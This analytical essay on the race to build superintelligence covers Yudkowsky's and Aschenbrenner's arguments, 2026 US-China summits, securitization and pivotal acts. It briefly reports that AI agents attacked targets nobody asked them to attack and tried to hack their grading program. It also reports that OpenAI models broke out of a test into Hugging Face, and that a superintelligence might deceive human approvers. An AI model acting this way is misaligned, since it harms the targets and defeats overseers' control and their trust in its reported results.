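Keeping cruel people out of power could therefore do a lot of good, if someone can recognise them. Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests of malevolence that people can't cheat, since a clever person can lie in the interviews and questionnaires that psychologists mostly use now. The most dangerous people may be especially hard to spot, because they have enough self-control to stay out of prison and no reason to see a therapist. Many dictators have convinced their people that they were selfless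 visionaries.

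## Does it matter who builds superintelligence first?

Yudkowsky has argued since 2004 that until somebody solves alignment, it hardly matters whether a democracy, a dictatorship or a terrorist group builds the first superintelligence. That seems at odds with the possibility that a cruel ruler with an obedient superintelligence could create something worse than extinction.

### The al-Qaeda question

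In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) says that people sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He answered that it would tile the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an.

The joke builds on an earlier example in the essay, in which an AI trained to make humans smile ends up tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Terrorists who tried to teach an AI their religion would fail in the same way, though he adds ironically that tiny Qur'ans would be much more worrisome. He was more worried about brilliant, well-intentioned university researchers with millions in venture capital than about terrorists, because he thought the outcome would be "exactly the same" and academics and companies were far more likely to get there first.

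His forecast about who would get there first looks good so far, since well-funded companies, not terrorists, lead the field in 2026. His claim about the outcome rests on a premise from the start of the essay, that without a technical solution, what the designer of a superintelligence wants makes no difference to the result. He therefore thought it premature to argue about what the machine should value while humanity had no prospect of controlling it. He suspected that people were drawn to the argument because our ancestors lived in tribes of a couple of hundred people, where shouting about politics could achieve something, and it still feels like progress.

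Yudkowsky then considers what happens if the condition fails and the al-Qaeda programmers are brilliant enough to solve the technical problem while keeping all their usual morals. He thinks humanity would still not be automatically doomed. People that careful might also fear their own mistakes, and ask what they would tell an American atheist who was writing a superintelligence, so that he didn't ruin the future of Islam. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. The only advice he might take is advice they would accept from him, which is to leave his own beliefs out of the machine and build it to do what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The terrorists expect that humanity would then embrace Islam and the atheist expects something else, but they can agree on the design.

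Yudkowsky wanted this design partly so that people would have no motive to fight over who wrote the first AI. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he still insisted that even the good guys should not build an AI that values an assortment of things they happen to approve of, such as libertarianism or socialism.

Yudkowsky's concession covers less than it seems to, because he assumes the terrorists he describes are humble as well as skilled. His essay also describes a man called Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world outright, and Yudkowsky excludes projects run by people like Dennis before asking whether the remaining AI projects would have anything to fight over. But people who fear power concentration are worried about someone like Dennis. His engineers could be extremely careful about their code and have no doubts at all about him. Pessimists should find this easy to believe,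 since they think a machine can be brilliant without being good.

Yudkowsky accepts that a project can solve every technical problem and still fail by choosing the wrong thing to do with the AI. He points out that most successful revolutions go on to wreak havoc. He thinks this kind of failure is rarer only because a project has to solve the technical problems first.

### From al-Qaeda to "anyone"

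The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* generalizes the answer about al-Qaeda. "Anyone" includes well-meaning researchers, whom Yudkowsky had already put in the same position as the terrorists.

In 2004 Yudkowsky still hoped his own side could succeed where others would fail. His essay from that year describes how MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, planned to win the race: it would find the money and the people, solve the technical problems, and start a superintelligence before anyone else built one carelessly. By 2025 he and Soares expected any group using anything like current methods to fail, so they saw no side worth backing. His reasoning had barely changed in those twenty-one years, but he had come to think it less likely that anyone, himself included, could do the job in time.

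### The case for getting there first

Many people with influence over AI accept that superintelligence is dangerous and conclude that the better side must build it before a worse one does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes this argument most fully in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*.

Aschenbrenner starts with military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had a technological lead of perhaps twenty or thirty years over Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war lasted a hundred hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two could give a country a similar advantage. He thinks that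 country could even find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used.

A dictatorship that built superintelligence first could impose its will abroad and make itself permanent at home. Aschenbrenner says he fears this partly because the Chinese government has worse values than ours. He also doesn't claim to know what the right values are, so he trusts societies that can notice and correct their errors.

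He also argues that China could catch up. In the decade before he wrote, it built about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thinks it could easily steal American algorithms or even finished models.

His best argument against the pessimists is that a large lead leaves room for safety. A country two years ahead could, for example, stop for six months at a critical moment or give much of its computing power to alignment research. With a lead of only two months, it could do neither without risking being overtaken, so both it and its rival would rush. On this view, whether anybody controls superintelligence depends partly on who is ahead and by how much. He considers a treaty "fanciful", because a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also understand what it could gain by cheating.

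Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more cautious version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that refusing to build AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that rushing to build it is reckless. He wants outside evaluators embedded in every leading company, limits agreed among democracies on the speed of development, and then whatever coordination with authoritarian governments proves possible. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

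Critics have attacked Amodei's AI slowdown plan from opposite sides. The plan asks the United States not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and the Chinese government called it a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) uses the race-to-win argument against Amodei.

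In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says he thinks the risk from AI depends heavily on how carefully people train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the view that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, it matters a great deal who builds it. He calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes people can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he adds, "we would stop." So he seems to agree with the pessimists about what a company should do if nobody can keep control of AI, and their disagreement is mostly over whether anyone can.

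### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, answered the race-to-win argument in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He criticized the "entente", Amodei's name for a plan in which a coalition of democracies scales up AI quickly, denies chips to its adversaries and uses its lead to win over the rest of the world. Amodei hoped this might bring an "eternal 1991", with democracy permanently on top. Tegmark expects it to bring permanent totalitarian rule by an AI instead.

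He distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because we are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He writes that most of what companies call alignment trains a model not to say bad things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views.

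He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. If a company claims to have one that it must hide from competitors, he argues, it is lying, because a company that lost the race would much rather its competitor's AI were under control than loose. (It might still keep the plan secret to improve its own chance of winning, so this is a bit quick.)

His alternative is "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. Each country would set binding safety standards in its own interest, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Regulators expect a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and he wants a comparable figure before anyone builds AGI. Once the United States and China both had such standards, they could press all other countries to adopt them.

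The plan works through self-interest only if both governments agree with Tegmark that AGI is uncontrollable. A government that thinks it has a good chance of controlling AGI will see an advantage in building it. One reader objected that the winning move is agreement, which is quite different from declining to play. Another raised the central question of whether loss of control is more dangerous than a nearly permanent dictatorship. That reader guessed that Amodei gives loss of control a fairly modest probability and permanent dictatorship a much higher one, and that people who worry most about AI do the reverse.

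In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI that was powerful enough to sweep aside factories, alliances and armies.

Amodei has supplied some evidence that careful builders, though perhaps better than careless ones, may still not be good enough. One of his two reasons for wanting to slow down was an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He warned against treating it as one company's failure, because similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

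### What is winning worth?

Suppose two builders are racing to build superintelligence. If each could control its system, the better builder would have a 90% chance of using it well and the worse builder a 10% chance. The better builder is also slightly more likely to have control. All the numbers here are invented.

| Chance of control (better and worse builder) | Good outcome if the better one is first | Good outcome if the worse one is first | Difference |
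|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 1.7 points |
| 60% and 50% | 54% | 5% | 49 points |

In the pessimistic row, replacing the worse builder with the better one adds 1.7 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. In the hopeful row it adds 49 points, about 29 times as much, although the builders' characters are the same in both rows. If both builders had the same chance of control, c, the difference would be 0.9c − 0.1c, or 0.8c, so halving the chance of control would halve how much it matters who builds superintelligence first.

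In the pessimistic row, more than half of the 1.7 points come from the better builder's extra percentage point of control, and the rest from its better intentions. In the hopeful row, intentions account for 40 of the 49 points. So a pessimist choosing between builders should care at least as much about their competence as about their intentions.

A supporter of racing can reply that 1.8% is eighteen times 0.1%, so if those are the odds, nearly all the chance of a good outcome depends on the better builder getting there first. This is right, and it would settle the matter if the only choice were between builders, but people can also try to slow everybody down.

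If the builders are equally likely to finish first, the chance of a good outcome is 0.95% in the pessimistic case and 29.5% in the hopeful one. Guaranteeing victory for the better builder adds 0.85 percentage points in the pessimistic case and 24.5 in the hopeful one. If a delay binding both builders raised each one's chance of control by eight points, it would add four points in both cases. A pessimist should therefore value the delay nearly five times as much as victory, while an optimist should value victory about six times as much as the delay. This means people who agree completely about the Chinese government could still disagree about the race because they differ on alignment.

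Aschenbrenner would object that a delay slows only the side that observes it. Suppose the better builder slows down alone, the worse builder is then certain to finish first, and the worse builder somehow still gets the eight extra points. In the pessimistic case, the chance of a good outcome is then 0.9%, slightly less than before anyone slowed down. In the hopeful case, it falls from 29.5% to 5.8%. Slowing down alone doesn't help in either case, which helps to explain why MIRI asks for a worldwide ban.

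The example counts tyranny and extinction as equally bad. Someone who would much rather live under a tyrant than die should look mainly at the chances of control, which are higher for the better builder by one point in the first row and ten in the second. Someone who fears a cruel ruler more than extinction would care more about keeping the worse builder from winning, but only in proportion to that builder's chance of control.

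### Racing against a careless rival

Fear of misalignment won't necessarily stop governments from racing to build superintelligence. A government could believe everything pessimists say about the danger and race harder because it thinks its rival is more careless.

Aschenbrenner fears that China might steal an American model, develop it less cautiously and reach superintelligence before the United States. Tegmark describes a camp of people in AI safety who consider superintelligence inevitable and so want their own group to build it first. The Singularity Institute's 2004 plan followed similar reasoning.

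Two frightened governments could race to build superintelligence even if neither wants power over anyone. Suppose each thinks it would have a 20% chance of keeping control of the superintelligence if it worked carefully and 10% if it rushed, while its rival would have only 2%. If it steps aside and the rival builds superintelligence, the chance that humans keep control is 2%. If it races and has an even chance of winning, that rises to 6% (half of 10% plus half of 2%). Both governments reason this way, so both race. They can't both be right about who is more careless, and perhaps neither is. If each would really have only a 2% chance of keeping control, they gain nothing by rushing.

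Each government's mistake is being confident in its own engineers, so persuading it that superintelligence is dangerous isn't enough. It has to believe that its own engineers would lose control too, which few governments like to hear.

A government that is pessimistic about alignment might still prefer racing to stepping aside if it thought a rival's winning would be even worse. But pessimism mainly lowers the value of winning, so a government should be willing to give up more for an agreement in which nobody builds superintelligence. A race also makes superintelligence arrive sooner. If the chance of controlling it is tiny whoever wins, a few more years of life for eight billion people may be worth more than a slightly better chance of control.

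Amodei denies that Anthropic is racing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He uses "Race to the Top" to mean adopting good practices that competitors then copy. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. But he admits there is a tension, because this method works best for the company in front, and being in front speeds up the whole field. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to an earlier essay of his, describes him as the responsible one on "a path likely to kill literally everyone".

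His proposal for outside evaluators could reduce fear of a careless rival if it were ever applied across borders, because each side could see how careful the other was. It could also backfire, because an evaluator who found the other side cutting corners would confirm the fear that drives the race.

### Washington and Beijing after Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Much of what people have since described as agreed comes from officials' remarks.

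The Chinese government's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), lists one agreement between the two sides, to map out an action plan for a stable relationship. It mentions AI only in Xi's own statements, where he said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It does not mention military AI or guardrails.

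The claim about military AI comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a CNBC interview the next day. He said the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision the technology makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview, he described the agreement as covering "major" military operations, which is much narrower. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

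BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on guardrails, and that Trump said he and Xi had talked about superintelligence without going into a definition. The missing definition matters because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, and the White House said after a September summit that both leaders had agreed on the term, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). So when American officials talk about keeping humans in charge of superintelligence, they may mean drones and chatbots.

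The September summit had a more practical result, as the leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, which Amodei describes as a hotline for reporting incidents. But they disagreed there over rules, with Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still disagreed in Shenzhen, where Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

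Meanwhile both countries kept competing. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, though he thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. The disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

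A rule that a human must approve every major strike would be worth having because it could stop a faulty or badly instructed system from starting a war, which is a real danger with the AI of 2026. Pessimists would say that the rule wouldn't stop a superintelligence, which could deceive the human approver or act without asking. The rule also wouldn't apply to a company training a stronger model in a data centre, since that isn't a military operation. None of the points reported from Shenzhen would limit how capable an AI either country may build.

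## Does talk of misuse push governments to race?

The United States and China kept competing over AI through the autumn of 2026 while their leaders talked about keeping it under human control. Some people who fear misalignment think warnings about misuse help drive such races. A government that fears AI in the wrong hands will tend to want control of it for itself. It will want secrecy to prevent theft, export controls to slow rivals, and perhaps a national project to build advanced AI first. Its rivals will notice and hurry too. If pessimists are right that nobody can control a superintelligence, this effort only brings catastrophe sooner.

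Worry about misuse leads naturally to government controls on who can use powerful AI. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "bad principal problem", in which a malicious person or group has a powerful AI that is aligned to them. It recommends that governments keep such people away from large computing clusters and limit the open release of the most powerful models. This is sensible advice against terrorists, and it doesn't require anyone to race. A government would go on to race only if it counted a rival state among the malicious actors and decided that blocking that state wasn't enough.

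### Securitization

Securitization means treating a subject as a threat to national security, which justifies exceptional measures and secrecy. The Danish scholar Ole Wæver introduced the term to international relations, and in the 1990s he and Barry Buzan developed the theory with colleagues in Copenhagen. They argued that a subject becomes a security matter only when somebody with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience accepts this. The government can then take steps that people would not normally tolerate. The subject itself need not have changed. For example, hunger and disease were old problems when the United Nations Development Programme began to promote the idea of "human security" in 1994.

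Treating something as a security matter doesn't determine what a government will do about it. Nuclear weapons are among governments' highest security concerns, yet the United States and China have both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo against using nuclear weapons developed after 1945, though other scholars dispute how much it explains. So people who want restraint have some reason to argue about which parts of AI governments should treat as a threat, as well as whether they should treat AI as one at all.

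Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks that governments will securitize frontier AI whatever anyone prefers, because states are powerful and the security risks are real. He also warns that trusting this process blindly could put frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. Barak has a similar fear, and in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* he opposes restricting advanced AI to "the blessed few" and wants safety rules that address specific, measurable risks. Both worry about who would hold the power, so their objection to securitization would stand even if alignment proved easy.

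### Who has stated the worry?

Few pessimists say outright that talk of misuse causes races. MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, an obvious place to look for the argument, mentions neither misuse nor races. MIRI says it aims to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It expects politicians to pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned AI would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI also asks governments to prepare an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing that would let them halt dangerous development later.

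MIRI says it puts this bluntly because many organisations already offer a milder message, audiences have grown numb to ordinary political language, and a mild message wouldn't move anybody to take such drastic measures. It particularly hopes to reach policy advisers with national security experience, because it thinks some of them reason carefully about risk. That choice of audience suggests that security thinking isn't MIRI's main fear.

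One reader who welcomed the strategy thought that many American policymakers had been told to fear AI because of bioweapons but had never heard a clear argument about misalignment. The reader's complaint was that misuse had crowded out misalignment. Soares's similar advice against campaigning on bioterrorism is based on candour and urgency. Neither claims that people who hear about misuse will go on to build a superintelligence.

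The clearest statement of the worry comes from a forum post by simeon_c (2023), in *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns*. Suppose the head of an AI company or a government worries mostly about misuse and also believes that, of everyone who might build AGI, they are morally the best. Simeon_c thinks this person should race, for three reasons:

- Whoever controls AGI will have unprecedented power over everyone else, so it's important to keep a worse person from getting it first.
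- Weaker AI might let a great many people make bioweapons before anyone has an AI strong enough to stop them, so the responsible builder should hurry to develop a defensive one.
- Companies can't reliably stop users from tricking models into helping, so the safest plan may be to release as little as possible and reach AGI quickly in private.

Someone who thinks alignment is hard should regard such a race as one of the worst possible developments. Companies in a hurry fix faults in the quickest way that works, skip tests for deception, and never learn what is happening inside their models. Simeon_c adds that these shortcuts raise the risk of accidents more than the risk of misuse, because a company can limit misuse by restricting access.

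The argument depends on both of its conditions, because an official who fears misuse but doubts that their own government is better than the others has little reason to race. Simeon_c also concedes that, apart from racing, people who fear misuse and people who fear accidents want mostly the same things, such as audits, licences and controls on computing power. The conflict is therefore narrower than the post's title suggests, though a race could easily do more harm than the audits prevent.

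Another forum commenter applied the same reasoning to the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, arguing that the founders acted largely out of fear that others would reach AGI first and impose their values on the world. If so, that fear helped create three of the main competitors in the race. But it was a fear of power concentration, which someone can have without worrying about terrorists.

### Telling racers that the race is suicidal

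In the comments on simeon_c's post, Greg Colbourn suggested that the best way to stop people racing is to convince them that everyone dies if anyone finishes the race. Tegmark later made this argument to governments. Paul Christiano, who is less pessimistic about alignment than MIRI, replied that the argument would not persuade most of the people who need to hear it.

He imagined a developer who thinks that going faster adds 0.03 percentage points to the risk of doom for every extra 1% of the future the developer gains. The extra risk is small partly because, if AI is that dangerous, somebody else would probably cause the catastrophe anyway. A developer who accepted those figures would stop only if they thought doom was more than 33 times as bad as owning the whole future was good (1 divided by 0.03). Ambitious people may well not weigh doom that heavily.

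Christiano would rather tell the public and policymakers that a 10% chance of AI takeover is plainly unacceptable, whoever takes the risk. He thought even a 1% chance was more than a government should let developers impose without much wider public consent. Colbourn objected that this was still asking for too little, since a system that is 99% safe would kill 80 million people in expectation.

Christiano's approach works well within one country, because a government can forbid a company to take a risk that the company would accept. It works less well between countries, because no authority can forbid the US or China to race. Each government has to conclude that racing is against its own interests, and that brings back the argument Christiano wanted to avoid.

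Neither simeon_c nor Christiano reports an experiment. They reason about what a sensible decision-maker would do after hearing a message, and real officials may react differently. A direct test would randomly assign people to receive a warning about terrorists, a warning about a foreign dictatorship, a warning about AI that nobody can control, or no warning, and then ask how much they support a national AI project and a treaty to stop such projects. The warnings about terrorists and a dictatorship would need to be separate because the argument about racing depends mostly on fear of a rival state. Even then, results from ordinary voters might not hold for officials who read intelligence reports about China daily.

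### What the United States did in 2026

Events in 2026 give a rougher test. In June, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require licensing. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, the administration still refused to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

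This looks much like securitization. The government used a tool meant for dangerous exports against an American company and did not disclose the rules. Export controls exist to keep technology from particular people abroad, so officials may have been worried about the wrong people getting it. But that is an inference from their choice of tool, and it doesn't show that warnings about misuse persuaded them.

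The measures also slowed American companies, at least for a few weeks. If fear of misuse only made governments race, the Commerce Department probably would not have taken the country's best models off the market. Someone who worries that talk of misuse fuels a race can answer that keeping a model from customers doesn't stop its developer from training a better one. In simeon_c's third reason for racing, a company releases very little and works as fast as it can in private.

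In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The method, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. There is better evidence of a motive in this case. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an unnamed US official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official described a worry about losing a lead, and a government would worry about that even if nobody had ever mentioned bioweapons.

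Trump has been more open about his reasons. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). He compared the fear that AI would kill everyone to global warming, which he has called a hoax, and complained that people who wanted to slow AI wanted to stop American progress. He also rejected cooperation with China because the United States was "leading by a lot". Four days earlier, at the United Nations, he had renamed AI "super intelligence" and promised to encourage it rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*).

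The Chinese analyst Mei Yang (2026), in *From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"*, interprets the new name as part of turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already cited competition with China in recommending a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

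The United States does have the secrecy, export controls and officials eager to win that we would expect if talk of misuse pushed governments to race, though its leaders mostly justify these policies as ways to stay ahead. Talk of misuse may have made the policies easier to defend, which is hard to check. But the United States had enough other reasons to compete with China.

### Security language in the service of restraint

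*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the language of national security throughout and argues against a bid for dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They describe rival states, terrorists and AI that escapes control as three threats to national security.

Their main proposal is deterrence. A country that tries to build a superintelligence might lose control of it and endanger every other country, or might succeed and dominate them. Both risks give rivals reason to sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. The authors call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think something like it already exists, and that governments could make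 it more stable by agreeing on how a confrontation would escalate, opening data centres to some inspection and building them far from cities.

Pessimists should like that this argument doesn't depend on persuading anyone that alignment is hard. A Chinese official would want to stop American engineers whether he expected them to fail or succeed at alignment. Tegmark's argument works only on an official who expects them to fail.

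To keep powerful AI from terrorists and other "rogue actors", the same authors propose non-proliferation. Governments would track advanced chips as they track uranium, developers would guard their models against theft, and companies would screen users the way suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders. These measures come from fear of misuse, but they would also make it harder for a careless group to get a powerful model, which is one thing pessimists want.

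Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, calls non-proliferation ordinary and obviously wise but seriously doubts that threats of sabotage would deter rivals. Each government would have to believe that its rival took superintelligence seriously, would attack, and would either succeed or start a total war. States have failed to stop far more obvious threats, and North Korea got nuclear weapons by gambling, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months. Mowshowitz still thinks it unwise to race for superintelligence with no way to control it, partly because that could provoke a rival that had not been trying very hard.

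The third part of the proposal is competitiveness, in which countries strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI and make more of their own chips. This is in tension with the rest of the proposal, because a country building up its military AI will have trouble convincing its rivals that it isn't seeking dominance, and they will have to guess where ordinary competition ends.

Fear of misuse has also led to practical safeguards. Governments and companies now test whether models can help with weapons, and MIRI itself has welcomed American guidance on misuse. The same fear sometimes supports calls to slow down. In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) mockingly summarizes Amodei's September appeal as saying that AI could cure cancer but could also unleash cyberattacks and bioterrorism, so everyone had better slow down. Ferguson thinks this is a poor way to make policy,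 but if his summary is fair, misuse was part of a case for restraint that several heads of AI companies later endorsed.

*The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* describes another way talk of familiar harms might help. People angry about many effects of AI could form a coalition that pushes for regulation and makes it politically damaging for a government to support AI companies. According to the essay, this could slow AI down as long as the idea of an existential race never becomes strong and securitization stays fairly weak. The events of 2026 have made both conditions harder to meet.

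The effect of a warning about misuse depends a lot on who is expected to do the misusing. Fear of terrorists gives Washington and Beijing a common enemy and some reason to cooperate, while fear of a foreign government makes each side's precautions look like preparations for attack. Writers who call both fears "misuse" make it easy for a reader to accept the warning about terrorists and then act on the one about China.

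### Do warnings about superintelligence advertise it?

Pessimists could themselves be encouraging governments to race. To explain why a superintelligence would be dangerous, they have to explain how powerful it would be, and a general may pay attention only to the power. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. It uses the comparison to explain why rivals would resort to sabotage, but the same comparison would also be an effective argument for funding a superintelligence project.

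An invented example shows how a warning can backfire. Suppose an official gives staying out of the race a score of 0, winning with an AI under control a score of 10, and losing control a score of −100. If the official thinks there is a 5% chance of losing control, racing scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. A warning then persuades the official that superintelligence would be twice as valuable to its owner. The score for winning rises to 20, the estimated chance of losing control stays at 5%, and racing now scores 14. If the warning had also raised that estimate to 20%, racing would have scored −4.

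In this example, doubling the prize raises the highest risk the official will accept from about 9% to about 17%. If a pessimist convinced the official that the risk was 90%, advertising the prize would do no harm. It could do harm with people who are only partly convinced, and there are probably many more of them.

Huxiu's *Will AI Kill Us, and Why Are Those Who Know It Best the Most Afraid?* (2026), a Chinese commentary, goes further and argues that markets and great-power rivalry turn every warning into more investment and more national competition. It adds that the same companies create new threats to computer security and sell the defences. The second claim is easy to believe. Supporting the first would require separating the investment caused by warnings from the investment that improving models would have attracted anyway, and AI's progress in 2026 gave investors plenty of other reasons.

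Trump's remarks don't fit the theory neatly either. He heard the warnings about extinction, dismissed them and wanted to race. Perhaps he believed the promise of power and ignored the danger, or perhaps he would have wanted to lead in any important technology.

Pessimists also face the problem that the people warning the public disagree with one another. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* points out that MIRI must argue that alignment will almost certainly fail if development continues, while researchers who think they can align AI must argue the opposite. An official who hears both may conclude that the experts don't know what the problem is and ignore them all. In the example, the official would then keep the 5% and remember the prize, since both groups agree that superintelligence would be immensely powerful.

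### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay that used the pessimists' language. *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) begins its list of dangers with misuse, including forged recordings of politicians and automated attacks on city water and power systems, then turns to autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. It then warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people didn't expect and might even threaten human survival.

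*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers were more cautious. Some may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and some Chinese readers interpret the key phrase more loosely, as "intelligence burst".

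Qing Yuan concludes that no country can deal with these dangers alone. The essay criticizes unnamed "individual countries" for treating AI too broadly as a security matter, imposing repeated export controls and forming exclusive clubs. It blames this for the low trust between great powers and the lack of progress on military AI and joint risk assessments. This is almost exactly the last step in the worry about misuse, in which one side's precautions make the other less willing to cooperate. But China badly wants the chips that those controls deny it, so it would have reason to make this complaint whether or not it was true.

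The essay is some evidence against the idea that warnings about uncontrollable AI only encourage governments to race, because an official journal in a rival state printed such a warning and used it to argue for cooperation. The essay is much weaker evidence that Western pessimists persuaded anyone. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that warnings from Anthropic's researchers had drawn attention in China, but that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks.

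Fear of losing control can also serve rivalry between countries. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's commentary *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Escapes Control?* (2026). It argued that America's market-led approach paid too little attention to safety and could easily let AI get out of control, and it cited the incident as proof. It also firmly rejected refusing to develop AI.

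Qing Yuan doesn't ask anyone to slow down either. The essay calls for red lines for safety but also room for companies to experiment, and it suggests that countries build trust through easier subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It ends by urging people to master AI as a rider masters a swift horse. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are discussing how AI could improve itself. Jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

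## Do pivotal acts show that pessimists accept concentrated power?

Before MIRI asked governments to halt the race to superintelligence, Yudkowsky argued that the first careful group to build a powerful AI would have to use it to stop everybody else. Pessimists call this kind of step a pivotal act. Critics say it means a few people would impose their will on the world. It also seems to require a very powerful AI that follows orders, which pessimists say nobody will have.

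### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, defines the term as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". "Pivotal" once covered catastrophes too, but by late 2021 researchers used it only for good events that secure a win or make one much more likely. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* describes first hearing the term discussed in 2020. The term spread quickly after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021, mostly among people who had never read the definition.

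The definition is deliberately strict because researchers are tempted to call any useful project pivotal. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace a disastrous one. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. Arbital also excludes achievements such as curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, since neither solves the alignment problem.

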